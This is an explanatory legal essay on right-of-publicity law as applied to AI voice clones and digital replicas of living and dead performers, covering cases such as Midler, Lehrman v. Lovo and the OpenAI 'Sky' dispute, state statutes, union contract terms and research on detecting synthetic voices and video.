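The right of publicity got its name in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953). Haelan had paid baseball players for the exclusive right to use their photographs to sell gum, and its rival Topps persuaded some of them to sign with it too. Topps argued that the players had only a right of privacy, a personal right not to have their feelings hurt, so they had nothing to sell to Haelan. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed. Judge Jerome Frank reasoned that famous people rarely mind seeing their pictures in advertisements but are very upset if they aren't paid, so they have a separate right in the commercial value of their photographs.

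The US Supreme Court has decided only one right of publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). Hugo Zacchini performed at an Ohio fair by being shot from a cannon into a net. A television reporter filmed the entire 15-second act against his wishes, and the station showed it on the news. The court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment did not protect the station, because people who had seen the entire act for free had less reason to pay for it. The dissenters feared that the ruling would make news editors timid.

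A digital replica can do the same economic damage, since a producer who has a convincing copy of an actor has less need to hire the actor. But Zacchini sued over footage of a performance he had given, while a replica shows a performance the actor never gave. The ruling therefore supports an actor's claim but doesn't settle it.

### Which state's law applies

To decide which state's law applies, a court may consider where the person lives, where the defendant acted or where the audience was, depending on the state. Jeffrey Sarver, an army bomb-disposal expert, sued in New Jersey over the film *The Hurt Locker*, saying its hero was based on him. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied California law because California had closer ties to the dispute. In 2016 it ruled that the First Amendment protected the film.

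New York has no court-made right of publicity, even though *Haelan* came from a New York court. Performers there rely on sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law, which prohibit using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. The use must take place in New York, and the person generally has one year to sue. In California, performers can use both a statute and a broader court-made right.

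### Whether people can identify the person

The leading case on sound-alikes is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial, but her manager said no. The agency licensed the song, hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The Ninth Circuit held that California's statute did not help Midler, because the voice in the commercial belonged to someone else. But it held that a company commits a wrong under California's court-made law if it deliberately imitates a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product.

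In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same court applied this rule to a radio commercial for Doritos. The singer Tom Waits refused all advertising on principle, so the ad agency hired a man who had spent years performing Waits's songs. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation of his voice. The appeals court upheld both awards and agreed that Waits could also sue for false endorsement, since listeners might think he had agreed to promote Doritos. It distinguished his voice from his musical style, which anyone may copy.

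In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the Ninth Circuit considered a humorous Samsung advertisement, set in the future, that showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a board like the one on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Viewers could tell that the robot stood for Vanna White, the show's hostess. The court ruled that the robot was not her "likeness" under the statute but that Samsung might still have taken her identity. The judges reasoned that if the law covered only names and faces, advertisers would find other ways to bring a celebrity to mind.

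When the full court declined to rehear the case, Judge Alex Kozinski dissented. "Overprotecting intellectual property is as harmful as underprotecting it," he wrote. He argued that the ruling let celebrities control anything that reminds people of them, including parody, and that nobody had taken White's name, face or voice. His argument is persuasive on the facts, because viewers could identify White mostly from the set and costume, which belonged to the show. It is less persuasive for a digital replica, which copies the person.

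New York's highest court accepted in *Lohan v. Take-Two Interactive* (2018) that a computer-generated figure, like a photograph, could count as a person's "portrait". The actress Lindsay Lohan still lost because the judges did not recognise her in the video game character she complained about.

### Covered uses and consent

California's statute covers uses on products and in advertising. In New York's statute, "trade" includes anything that draws customers to a business, but not news or matters of public interest.

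With AI products, the same output can be both the product and an advertisement for it. The app Reface lets users swap faces with celebrities in photos and videos. Kyland Young, who appeared on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued Reface's maker, NeoCortext, arguing that the watermarked images from the free version were advertisements for the paid one. Perkins Coie's *Reface/Off?* (2023) reports that a federal court in California refused to dismiss the suit. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit also allowed it to proceed, according to Piracy Monitor's *Identity*.

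If the performer signed a contract, the question of consent usually comes down to whether its wording covers the new use.

### When free speech protects the imitation

Advertising has weaker First Amendment protection than films, books and games. For expressive works, California courts use the "transformative use" test, which the state's supreme court adapted from copyright law in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup had sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The court held that an artist may use a celebrity's likeness without permission if it is raw material for something new, but not if the likeness is essentially the whole work. In a close case, a judge can also consider whether the work sells mainly because the celebrity is famous. Saderup lost because his drawing, though skilful, was a literal picture of the Stooges. Two years later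 the same court protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-worm villains.

Two federal appeals courts applied the test to computer-generated people in 2013. Electronic Arts' college football games left out the players' names but matched their jersey numbers, heights, weights and positions. Ryan Hart, a former Rutgers quarterback, and Sam Keller, who had played for Arizona State, sued separately. Both courts ruled against the company because the games showed each athlete's double playing football, which was what had made him known. The courts reached this result even though users could change the double's appearance. One judge dissented in each case, arguing that the court should have considered the creativity of the whole game rather than one figure in it.

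A realistic digital replica will nearly always fail the test if judges look only at the likeness, because its purpose is to look like the original. If they consider the whole film instead, almost any replica in a scripted drama could pass.

*De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018) favours film-makers. Catherine Zeta-Jones played Olivia de Havilland in *Feud*, a television series about the rivalry between her fellow stars Bette Davis and Joan Crawford. De Havilland sued because nobody had asked her permission. A California appeals court dismissed the case, ruling that film-makers can portray real people without their consent and that even a living legend "does not own history". It added that the portrayal was transformative in any case, since her character appeared for under 17 minutes of a series lasting more than six hours.

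In 2026, a California court struck out claims against Netflix by Lance Hara, a drag performer who said an animated series had used his likeness for a small character. Fenwick's *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California* concludes that using a likeness is legally safer when it becomes part of a larger expressive work, and that the ruling is likely to help video game developers.

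Neither *Feud* nor the Netflix series used a digital replica. If FX had used a replica of the young de Havilland instead of hiring Zeta-Jones, it could still have argued that it was telling a true story. De Havilland could have replied, as the football players did, that the replica was doing what she was famous for, which was acting. The film-maker probably has the better case in a biographical drama, provided viewers know they are watching a replica. The actor has the better case if the replica plays a fictional detective, because the film is then not about her and the replica only saves the cost of hiring her.

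Courts elsewhere use other tests. Missouri's supreme court asks whether a product mainly exploits the commercial value of someone's identity or mainly makes an expressive point. In 2003, the year the Winter brothers lost in California, it used this test to let the hockey player Tony Twist sue over a comic-book gangster who shared his name.

### What copyright leaves out

Federal copyright law lets anyone make a new recording that imitates an old one, however closely, as long as they do not reuse the original sounds. It does not protect a voice, because a voice, unlike a recording, is not fixed in any medium.

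Copyright can also defeat a publicity claim. If the complaint is really about someone copying or distributing a protected work, federal law overrides the state claim. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), a singer lost on this ground after a record company used a sample of her own recording. In *Fleet v. CBS* (1996), film actors lost because they complained only about the distribution of a film in which they had performed. A studio that reissues an actor's real scenes is therefore much safer than one that makes new scenes with her replica.

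Courts still disagree about where this limit falls. In *Delacruz v. Roc Nation*, a July 2026 case that did not involve AI, a model said she had agreed to a swimwear campaign only on social media, and that the company also put her on billboards. The federal court held that copyright law overrode her publicity claim. Tushnet (2026) leans towards the opposite answer in *court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented*. Her claim does look stronger than the film actors', because the billboards used the model's image to sell something and she had never agreed to them.

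### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. In 2019 and 2020, anonymous customers hired them through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. The facts that follow come from the actors' complaint. *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025) explains that the judge had to assume the complaint was true at that stage.

Lehrman's customer told him the recordings were for internal academic research. He asked for a guarantee that they would not be used for anything else, got one, and received $1,200. Sage's customer told her she was reading test scripts for radio advertisements that nobody outside the company would hear, and paid her $400. The customers were a Lovo employee and, according to the actors, Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee. Lovo sold subscriptions to software that reads text aloud in AI voices.

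In July 2023 the two actors heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating part of a podcast about the Hollywood strikes. The podcast's makers had used Lovo, which was selling a clone of Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow" and one of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo had also played Sage's real voice next to her clone in a pitch to investors. When the actors complained, Lovo replied that it had permission, that few people used the voices and that it had taken them down. The actors say the voices stayed available. They sued in May 2024 on behalf of themselves and other voice actors.

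Judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss in July 2025.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages could form a binding contract that limited how Lovo used the recordings |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Survived | The word "voice" includes an AI copy of a living person's voice |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised customers full commercial rights that it did not have |
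| Copyright in Sage's recording, which Lovo played to investors | Survived | Lovo used the actual recording without a licence for promotion |
| Copyright, for training the AI | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The actors had not explained what training involves |
| Copyright in the clones' speech, including customers' use of it | Dismissed | The clones made new recordings |
| False endorsement | Dismissed | The actors' voices worked mainly as a product, not as a brand |
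| False advertising under the Lanham Act | Dismissed | The law does not cover false statements about licensing |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The claim repeated the contract claim and showed no out-of-pocket loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | New York's statute replaces such claims over a person's identity |

On the New York statute, Lovo mainly argued that because the state had passed a separate law on digital replicas of the dead, it must have meant to leave out replicas of the living. Oetken rejected this because New York courts had already applied the older law to computer-made images of living people, so legislators had no need to add them. He also ruled that giving the clones invented names did not protect Lovo.

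The actors sued more than a year after much of Lovo's conduct, but a new publication can restart the one-year limit. Oetken thought it plausible that a clone restarts it by continuing to produce new speech. This matters to other performers, who may not discover a voice clone until long after its release.

Oetken dismissed the false endorsement claim, although he accepted that a voice can identify someone and that a person need not be a celebrity to bring the claim. He reasoned that clients paid Lehrman and Sage for the sound of their narration, so their voices were what they sold. He compared them with Babe Ruth, whose heirs lost a case over a calendar because the baseball player's photographs were part of its contents and did not suggest who had made it. He also worried that allowing the claim would let established voice actors sue beginners who happened to sound like them, since trademark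 law does not require any intention to copy.

A jury never tested the actors' account. They filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the claim about training, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. Before the hearing on that request, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) gives the date as 27 May. Oetken paused the case the next day.

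Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. If 1,000 voice actors shared all the assets, each would get about $245. The ruling helps future claimants more than it helps Lehrman and Sage, although it is one trial judge's decision, which other courts don't have to follow.

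### Greene v. Google

David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, sued Google in California in January 2026. Users of NotebookLM, Google's tool for turning documents into AI-narrated podcasts, had told him that its male host sounded like him. Google says it based the voice on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. The lawsuit cites a software analysis that gave a confidence of 53% to 60% that Google had trained the voice on Greene's recordings, which is weak evidence on its own.

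Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene's complaint was really about the copying of his broadcasts and so fell under copyright law. In July 2026 Judge Charles Breyer sent it back to state court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) distinguishes what goes into an AI system from what comes out. Greene's claims concern the voice that listeners hear, so they do not depend on how Google made it. Google also argued that *Midler* involved a human imitator. Breyer replied that *Midler* was about imitating voices in general, and called Greene's claims "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

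Breyer did not decide whether Google had imitated Greene. If Google's account is true, Greene will probably need to show that the company chose or adjusted the actor's voice to sound like his own. He will also have to persuade the state court that a rule made for a famous singer should protect a radio host's speaking voice.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee already had a statute protecting people's names, photographs and likenesses, mainly against use in advertising. In March 2024 Governor Bill Lee signed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, which extended the protection to voices from that July. The Act defines a voice as a sound that people can readily identify as a particular person's, whether it is the real voice or a simulation. A claimant therefore doesn't have to be a famous singer like the claimant in *Midler*.

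The act also goes beyond advertising. Someone who knowingly makes an unauthorised voice or likeness available to the public can be liable even if they aren't using it to sell anything. A company can also be liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. That wording fits an app built to clone named singers much better than it fits a general video generator, since most of what people make with a general generator doesn't copy anyone. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists who have signed exclusive contracts with them. This helps artists who can't afford a lawyer, but it also puts a company in charge of enforcing a personal right.

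The act has exceptions for news, criticism, satire and parody, to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. Film-makers may also depict a real person as that person, unless viewers would wrongly believe they were watching an authentic recording. This exception would protect a series like *Feud*, but perhaps not a version that used a digital replica without disclosing it.

The first major lawsuit under the act concerns an alleged human imitator rather than AI. The trust that controls Johnny Cash's publicity rights sued Coca-Cola over a college football commercial that began airing in August 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit over sound-alike singer* reports that the trust alleges the company hired a tribute singer to imitate Cash. In its answer, Coca-Cola admitted that the voice was not Cash's but denied using a sound-alike,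 according to Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash ‘sound-alike’ claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit*. That admission does not settle the case for Coca-Cola, because the act covers simulations. The question is whether listeners would readily identify the voice as Cash's. The answer will affect AI companies and tribute singers, who earn their living from the resemblance.

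### OpenAI's "Sky" voice

OpenAI added five voices to ChatGPT in September 2023, including one called Sky. In May 2024 it demonstrated a more conversational version, and many listeners thought Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the film *Her* (2013). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration. Johansson then disclosed that she had declined Altman's request in September 2023 to voice the system, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. She called the voice "eerily similar" to her own and hired lawyers, and OpenAI withdrew Sky.

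OpenAI said Sky was the natural voice of another professional actress. It said it had chosen its five voice actors from more than 400 submissions and recorded them in June and July 2023, before Altman approached Johansson. The Washington Post reviewed documents and recordings that supported this timing, and the actress's agent told the paper that nobody had mentioned Johansson or *Her* to her client. Researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with the voices of about 600 actresses for NPR. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than those of 98% of the other actresses, but the software often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as closer still.

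No court has ruled on the dispute, but it can be taken through the five questions.

Johansson would want California law to apply, because OpenAI is based there and *Midler* covers human sound-alikes. New York, where she has long had a home, is a riskier choice because Oetken's ruling concerned direct copies of the actors' own voices, and the state has no court-made right she could use instead.

People can probably identify her from Sky's voice. Her own voice is well known, and she said that friends and news outlets could not tell Sky's voice from hers. OpenAI would point to the NPR test as evidence that Sky's voice is a fairly common type.

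Johansson could easily show that the use is covered, because OpenAI used the voice in a product it sells and in a public demonstration of that product.

*Did she consent?* She refused, as Midler's manager had. The other actress did consent, but only to the use of her own voice.

OpenAI would struggle to argue that the First Amendment protects the use, because a voice assistant that reads out recipes is not commenting on Johansson or telling a story about her.

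Johansson would have the most trouble proving that the imitation was deliberate, as *Midler* requires. Altman's offers and his post suggest that he valued the resemblance. But if OpenAI's dates are right, it recorded the actress before it approached Johansson. OpenAI could still have chosen the actress for her resemblance to Johansson, but Johansson would need casting notes or messages showing that it did, and the reporting suggests it did not. On the public evidence, she would probably lose this claim.

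A false endorsement claim might suit Johansson better, because it doesn't require intent. She would argue that Altman's post encouraged people to think she had taken part. OpenAI would reply that a one-word reference to a film is not an endorsement by its star. Copyright would not help her, because another actress speaking new words in her own voice does not copy a recording.

If resemblance alone were enough to break the law, the actress who voiced Sky could lose work because a more famous woman sounds like her. *Midler*'s focus on deliberate imitation protects the actress, but it also makes cases harder for famous people to prove.

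### Whether fifty sets of rules are better than one

National Law Review presents the lack of a federal right of publicity as the main problem after the Lovo ruling. If other courts also reject the trademark and copyright claims, people whose voices an AI company clones will depend on their state's law. Lehrman and Sage were lucky to live in a state whose statute covers voices and protects people who are not famous. Under *Midler* alone, an audiobook narrator few listeners could name would have had little chance of winning. The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would create one national right.

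The case for state law is that judges and legislators can adjust it to the kind of speech involved and correct mistakes without changing the rule for the whole country. Oetken wrote that New York's statute was better suited than copyright or trademark law to balancing the interests in a person's voice. He also gave examples of what can go wrong when identity rights become too strong and too easy to sell. In one, the society to which Jacques Cousteau had assigned his rights stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business.

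In his *White* dissent, Kozinski identified a weakness in this argument. A company can rarely keep a national advertisement out of one state, and a court may apply the law of the celebrity's home state wherever the advertisement appeared. Cautious companies therefore follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, so other states' more permissive laws do little to protect speech. A voice actor in a state with weak protection benefits less from this caution than a star does, because a company that clones little-known voices may not expect anyone to sue.

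## Using the voice or face of a performer who has died

Bela Lugosi played Dracula for Universal Pictures in 1931 and died in 1956. Universal later licensed companies to put his face on merchandise, and his widow and son sued. In *Lugosi v. Universal Pictures* (1979), the California Supreme Court ruled against them. It held that the right to profit from his name and face was personal to Lugosi and ended with his death. His heirs therefore did not inherit it, although they would have inherited a copyright.

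A California statute reversed this in 1985. It turned the right into property that heirs could inherit or sell. The right initially lasted 50 years after death, and since 1999 it has lasted 70. Because the statute is retroactive, it also protected Lugosi, until August 2026.

But the 1985 law covered merchandise and advertising and exempted films, plays and songs. A studio could have put a computer-generated Lugosi in a new horror film without anyone's permission. SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* warned members that protection of their likeness was "very limited after death", even in California.

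### Replicas of the dead in California and New York

California closed most of this gap in September 2024. *AB-1836 Use of likeness* (California Legislature, 2024) requires consent from whoever holds the rights before anyone produces, distributes or makes available a replica of a dead personality in a film or sound recording.

New York has had a rule on replicas of dead performers since May 2021, but at first a producer could avoid it by stating in the credits that nobody had authorised the replica. New York State Senate bill *S. 8391* (2025) removed that defence. The change took effect on 11 December 2025, according to *New York State Legislature’s Preliminary Response to AI* (2025), an alert from the law firm MSK. The current text of the rule is in *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*.

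| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Anyone whose name, voice or appearance had commercial value at death or because of it | Professional actors, singers, dancers and musicians with such value who had their legal home in New York |
| Earlier deaths | Included | Only deaths on or after 29 May 2021 |
| Duration | 70 years | 40 years |
| Knowledge | Not required | The user must know that it is a replica and that the rights holder has not authorised it |
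| Payment | $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is higher | $2,000 or actual damages, whichever is higher, plus profits from the use and possibly punitive damages |

The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would allow protection for up to 70 years after death.

New York's cut-off date is in a part of the 2020 bill that never entered the state's code. In *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*, the law professor Tyler Ochoa suggests that the date helped persuade the film studios' association to accept the law. Ochoa had signed the association's statements against earlier versions. He notes that courts applying California's law look to where the person had their legal home at death. Marilyn Monroe's was in New York, and she died before New York's cut-off date, so neither state's law protects her.

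California and New York both allow replicas without consent in news, criticism, satire, parody, documentaries and biographical works, and for fleeting or incidental uses. A producer can therefore use a dead star's replica in a film about her life, but needs permission to cast her as a fictional detective. California's biographical exception does not apply if the producer intends viewers to believe they are watching an authentic recording in which she took part, and they do believe it. New York has no such limit. Both statutes also exempt political campaigns.

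The New York amendment fixed a problem that Ochoa had found in the original law. The law's 40-year limit referred only to a "deceased personality", while its replica rule protected a "deceased performer", so a court could have read the replica right as lasting forever. The amendment defines a deceased performer as a kind of deceased personality. As a side effect, the replica rule no longer protects a working actor whose name and face had no commercial value.

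Another drafting problem in both statutes is an older clause that limits liability to uses on products or services or in advertising. Neither legislature changed this clause when it extended the law to films, so a producer could argue that a replica in a drama isn't covered. The argument will probably fail, because courts usually avoid readings that leave a new rule with almost no effect, but a well-funded defendant could still litigate it.

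### When the family disagrees

A performer can leave these rights to anyone by will or trust, or sell them while alive. If a Californian performer does neither, the rights go to the spouse, children and grandchildren, or to the parents if there are no such relatives. Consent must come from people who together hold more than half of the rights.

Suppose an actor leaves a widow and two children but no will. The widow holds half the rights and each child a quarter. Because consent must come from the owners of more than half the rights (at least 51% in New York), the widow cannot license a replica unless one of the children agrees, and the children cannot license one without her. If she wants a film and both children oppose it, nobody can give valid consent. The same threshold applies to enforcing the rights, so a family split this way could also struggle to sue a company that used a replica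 without permission.

The heirs must also register their claim with the state. In California they cannot recover damages for a use before they registered, and in New York they cannot sue over such a use.

### Consent under the union contract

Under the Hollywood film and television contract, a performer's consent continues after death unless the performer limited it. If the producer needs new consent, it must ask the performer's authorised representative, usually the estate, or the union if it cannot find a representative. These terms are much better for performers than the studios' reported demand in 2023 to use scans of dead actors without asking the estate or the union.

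Some members asked why the union should have any say. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) answers that the contract already had a similar rule for reusing old clips, and that without this one, little would stop a producer who could not find the estate. The union promised to check first that the producer had tried every reasonable way to find the representative. Its position is still awkward, because it also represents living actors who might want the part. It said it expected to set up a system for members to leave instructions, which would be a better guide than its own judgement.

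A performer's death can also expand what a studio may do under an existing consent. If an actress who agreed to replicas in a planned trilogy dies after the first film, the requirement that the studio also employ her no longer applies, and it can use her replica in the other two films without asking her estate.

The Association of Talent Agents lists no change to these rules in 2026. Crabtree-Ireland told the news agency AFP that replicas of a "living or deceased performer" need informed consent and fair pay (France 24, *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI*, 2026). His statement is slightly too broad, because the contract has a free-speech exception for independently created replicas. Where consent is required, the new minimum for these replicas also applies to performers who have died, so an estate with little bargaining power could receive $1,283 and residuals.

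### Darth Vader, Val Kilmer and George Carlin

James Earl Jones, the voice of Darth Vader, had agreed by 2022 that Lucasfilm could recreate his voice with software trained on his old recordings. He died in September 2024. In May 2025, Epic Games added a Vader to *Fortnite* that talked with players in Jones's voice, with his family's support. A language model generated the replies during play. Players soon got Vader to swear, and Epic changed the software to stop it.

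SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary. The union complained that the company had not given notice or bargained before replacing work that union actors could have done. Some of its members had imitated Jones's Vader in earlier games. The union did not dispute the family's right to license Jones's voice, but the family could not waive the union's right to bargain for those actors.

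Jones lived in New York, where the replica rule at the time covered fictional characters only in a "scripted" work. Ochoa had questioned this limit because AI can improvise dialogue. If Epic had used the voice without permission, it could have argued that its Vader had no script, but the 2025 amendment removed the word "scripted" from the rule.

Val Kilmer agreed to play a priest in the film *As Deep as the Grave*, but he was too ill to shoot his scenes and died in April 2025. The film-makers created his performance with AI, with the support of his estate and his children. Kilmer had accepted the part, and he had worked with a voice-cloning company in 2021 after throat cancer damaged his voice. His family therefore had good reason to think he would have approved of the AI performance, although he never saw or shaped it.

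In January 2024 the podcast *Dudesy* released an hour-long special imitating the voice of the comedian George Carlin, who died in 2008 and had not agreed to such a use. The special included jokes about events after his death. The makers presented it as the work of an AI, but after Carlin's estate sued, a spokeswoman for one of the hosts said a human had written the jokes. In a settlement that April, the makers agreed to take the special down permanently and not to use Carlin's voice or likeness again without the estate's approval.

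No court ruled on the Carlin claims, and the special came out before California changed its law. Anyone who released it today with a cloned voice would probably rely on the statute's exception for satire. The special satirised American society, and the statute does not require satire to be about the person copied. The estate could reply that this reading would let anyone clone a dead satirist to perform new satire, which is the work the estate would otherwise license. The estate has the better argument, but the other side has a real chance of winning because of how the exception is worded.

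### What a family's permission cannot settle

In March 2024, videos on Chinese platforms showed the singer and actor Qiao Renliang, who died in 2016, greeting his fans. Strangers had made them with AI. His father said nobody had consulted the family, and he asked for the content to be removed. There were later reports that it had come down, but Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, could not confirm that it was gone from every platform.

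Shi and DiFranzo point out that the family's permission would not have shown that the greeting reflected anything Qiao had said. An AI-generated label would not have shown this either, nor would it have resolved the lack of permission. They want separate records of who authorised such a video, which sources and guesses produced the words, and how someone can object.

Two private projects in their study show the difference. James Vlahos interviewed his dying father for about twelve hours and built a chatbot that answered with recorded stories and lines written in advance. It could fail to answer when it had no suitable material. Joshua Barbeau gave a language model old messages from his dead fiancée, and it wrote new ones in her style. Barbeau knew her well enough to judge whether a message sounded like her, but there is no public record that she had agreed to this.

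Invented words matter much more when a replica appears as the actor, as Qiao's did, than when it plays a fictional role, because nobody takes a character's lines for the actor's opinions. Yet the American statutes are strictest about fictional roles and most permissive about biographical ones. California's limit on false impressions protects the actor only if viewers mistake the scene for an authentic recording, so a film that openly uses a replica can still show a dead actress giving a political speech she would have strongly opposed.

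Families who object may also have trouble finding out how to complain. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public pages of 93 services, including memorial sites, chatbots of the dead and voice-cloning tools. Of these, 65 either took the uploader's word that they had permission or did not make clear how the service checked. Only 11 described a reasonably clear process for impersonation complaints or takedowns. One researcher coded the pages, which were mostly in English, and some services may have better procedures that they do not publish.

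### Heirs, history and living actors

The case for giving heirs control is that they knew the performer and will often care how the performer is portrayed. Qiao's father, for example, could object on his dead son's behalf. But California and New York both treat the right as property that heirs can sell, and a buyer can sell it again. The person who approves a replica may therefore be a company employee who never met the performer. Even close relatives may be paid only if they approve the replica.

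For this reason, a family's refusal deserves more weight than its permission. Permission puts new words in the performer's mouth based on someone else's guess about whether the performer would have agreed. Kilmer's family knew he had chosen the role, but the heirs of a star who died before voice cloning existed usually have much less to go on.

Film-makers and technology companies worry instead that heirs will block unflattering history. In CCIA's *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024), a group of industry associations asked California legislators to limit the bill's liability to uses that cause harm and to distinguish between an AI system's developer, the company that deploys it and the user. The $10,000 minimum does apply even if the estate lost no money, but it exists partly because harm to a dead person's reputation is hard to price. The biographical exceptions also protect most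 historical films, and a director whose project falls outside them can still hire a human actor to play the dead star.

Living actors have no part in the deal between a studio and an estate, although one of them might have had the role. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives the example of James Dean, whom producers cast in a film in 2019, 64 years after his death. A dead star already has an audience, does not age and cannot refuse a sequel. The 2026 contract's principle favouring human performance may not help living actors, because the Association of Talent Agents' summary counts replicas as human performance and makes no exception for replicas of the dead.

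Producers have a better case for using a dead actor's face or voice when the actor died partway through the shoot. Recasting could mean discarding finished scenes, including the actor's own last performance, and everyone else on the film has an interest in its release. These reasons don't apply when a studio casts a long-dead star in a new part, and the studio could offer the role to someone who needs the work.

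### Instructions a performer can leave

Consent under the union contract continues after death by default, so a performer who wants it to end at death should write "this consent ends on my death" into each replica agreement. A will cannot revoke the consent later, because both states' statutes preserve contracts in which a performer signed away the rights during their lifetime.

Naming one person in a will to hold the rights to a performer's voice and likeness can help avoid deadlock between heirs, such as a widow and her children. If the will does not mention these rights, they go to whoever receives the rest of the estate. Robin Williams left his rights to a charity and also restricted their use for 25 years after his death in 2014.

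A performer who would accept some uses could write a clause like this one:

> I leave all rights in my name, voice and likeness to my sister Ana, as trustee. She may allow a replica of me only to finish a film I had started shooting, and only with lines from a script I had received. She may not allow one in an advertisement, in a new role, or in any product that generates its own words.

This would have ruled out both the talking Vader and Kilmer's priest, since Kilmer never started shooting. A performer who would welcome a role like Kilmer's could change "started shooting" to "agreed to appear in". Making Ana a trustee gives her a legal duty to follow the instructions. If she simply inherited the rights, a court might treat the instructions as only a wish. She should register her claim with the state soon after the death and give her contact details to the union, so that no producer can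 say it couldn't find her.

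## Detecting a synthetic voice or face and identifying whose it is

Suppose a narrator finds an audiobook on sale that she never recorded, in what sounds like her voice. She may have to show both that software produced the reading and that the voice is hers. These need different tests, because a human impersonator can sound like her and an AI-generated voice can sound like nobody in particular.

In some disputes, the only open question is whose voice was copied, as when a publisher labels an audiobook as AI-narrated. Listeners are often better at answering that question than at detecting AI. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that people judged a clone and the real voice to be the same person about 80% of the time, but correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

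### What people can hear and see

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about single audio clips. About half the clips were real, and the rest came from 138 speech systems. Players spotted 71.2% of the fakes but accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings. In a 2021 version of the game, both figures were about 73%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech. They may be right, but two of their three collections of real recordings are newer than the 2021 study, so the choice of clips could explain some of the drop in real recordings accepted. Voices from commercial services were the hardest to catch, and players spotted 61.3% of them.

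Voice clones fool listeners more often than invented voices do. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played 50 people real voices, clones of those voices and voices that a commercial tool had invented. The listeners judged 72% of the real voices to be human, compared with 70% of the clones and 39% of the invented voices. Each clone needed about four minutes of recorded speech. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the clips, which may have made the real speakers sound less human than usual. They generated the synthetic voices in 2024, so today's invented voices may be more convincing.

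Knowing the speaker may not help people much in detecting a cloned voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who knew a professor correctly judged a clone of the professor's voice only 37% of the time. A colleague's opinion that a clip "must be real" is therefore weak evidence.

People are worse at spotting fakes from recent video generators than older kinds of fake. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips of people talking to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, in *DF26*. The volunteers recognised 76.0% of the real clips as real but only 52.6% of the clips from seven recent generators as fake. They caught about 70% and 75% of the fakes in two collections of older kinds, such as face swaps.

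The most convincing clips came from an open model that animated the first frame of a real video. Volunteers called these clips fake 25.2% of the time and called real clips fake 24.0% of the time. Anyone with a good photograph of an actor can use the same method. Longer clips with sound would give viewers more clues, but several newer generators have come out since the researchers made these fakes in early 2026.

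### Why automatic detectors fail on real uploads

Engineers train a detector on real and synthetic examples. It learns to recognise small traces that generators leave, such as unusual patterns in the high frequencies of a voice, and gives each new file a score. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the score threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real files it wrongly flags. A detector that guessed at random would have an equal error rate of 50%.

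Detectors that score well in the laboratory can do much worse on audio from online platforms. For *Fake Speech Wild*, Xie, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 254 hours of real and synthetic Chinese speech from Bilibili, YouTube, Douyin and Ximalaya. A detector with an equal error rate of 0.22% on its usual laboratory test had a rate of 32.51% on this collection. When the researchers trained it on more varied data, including some audio from the platforms, the rate fell to 11.58%.

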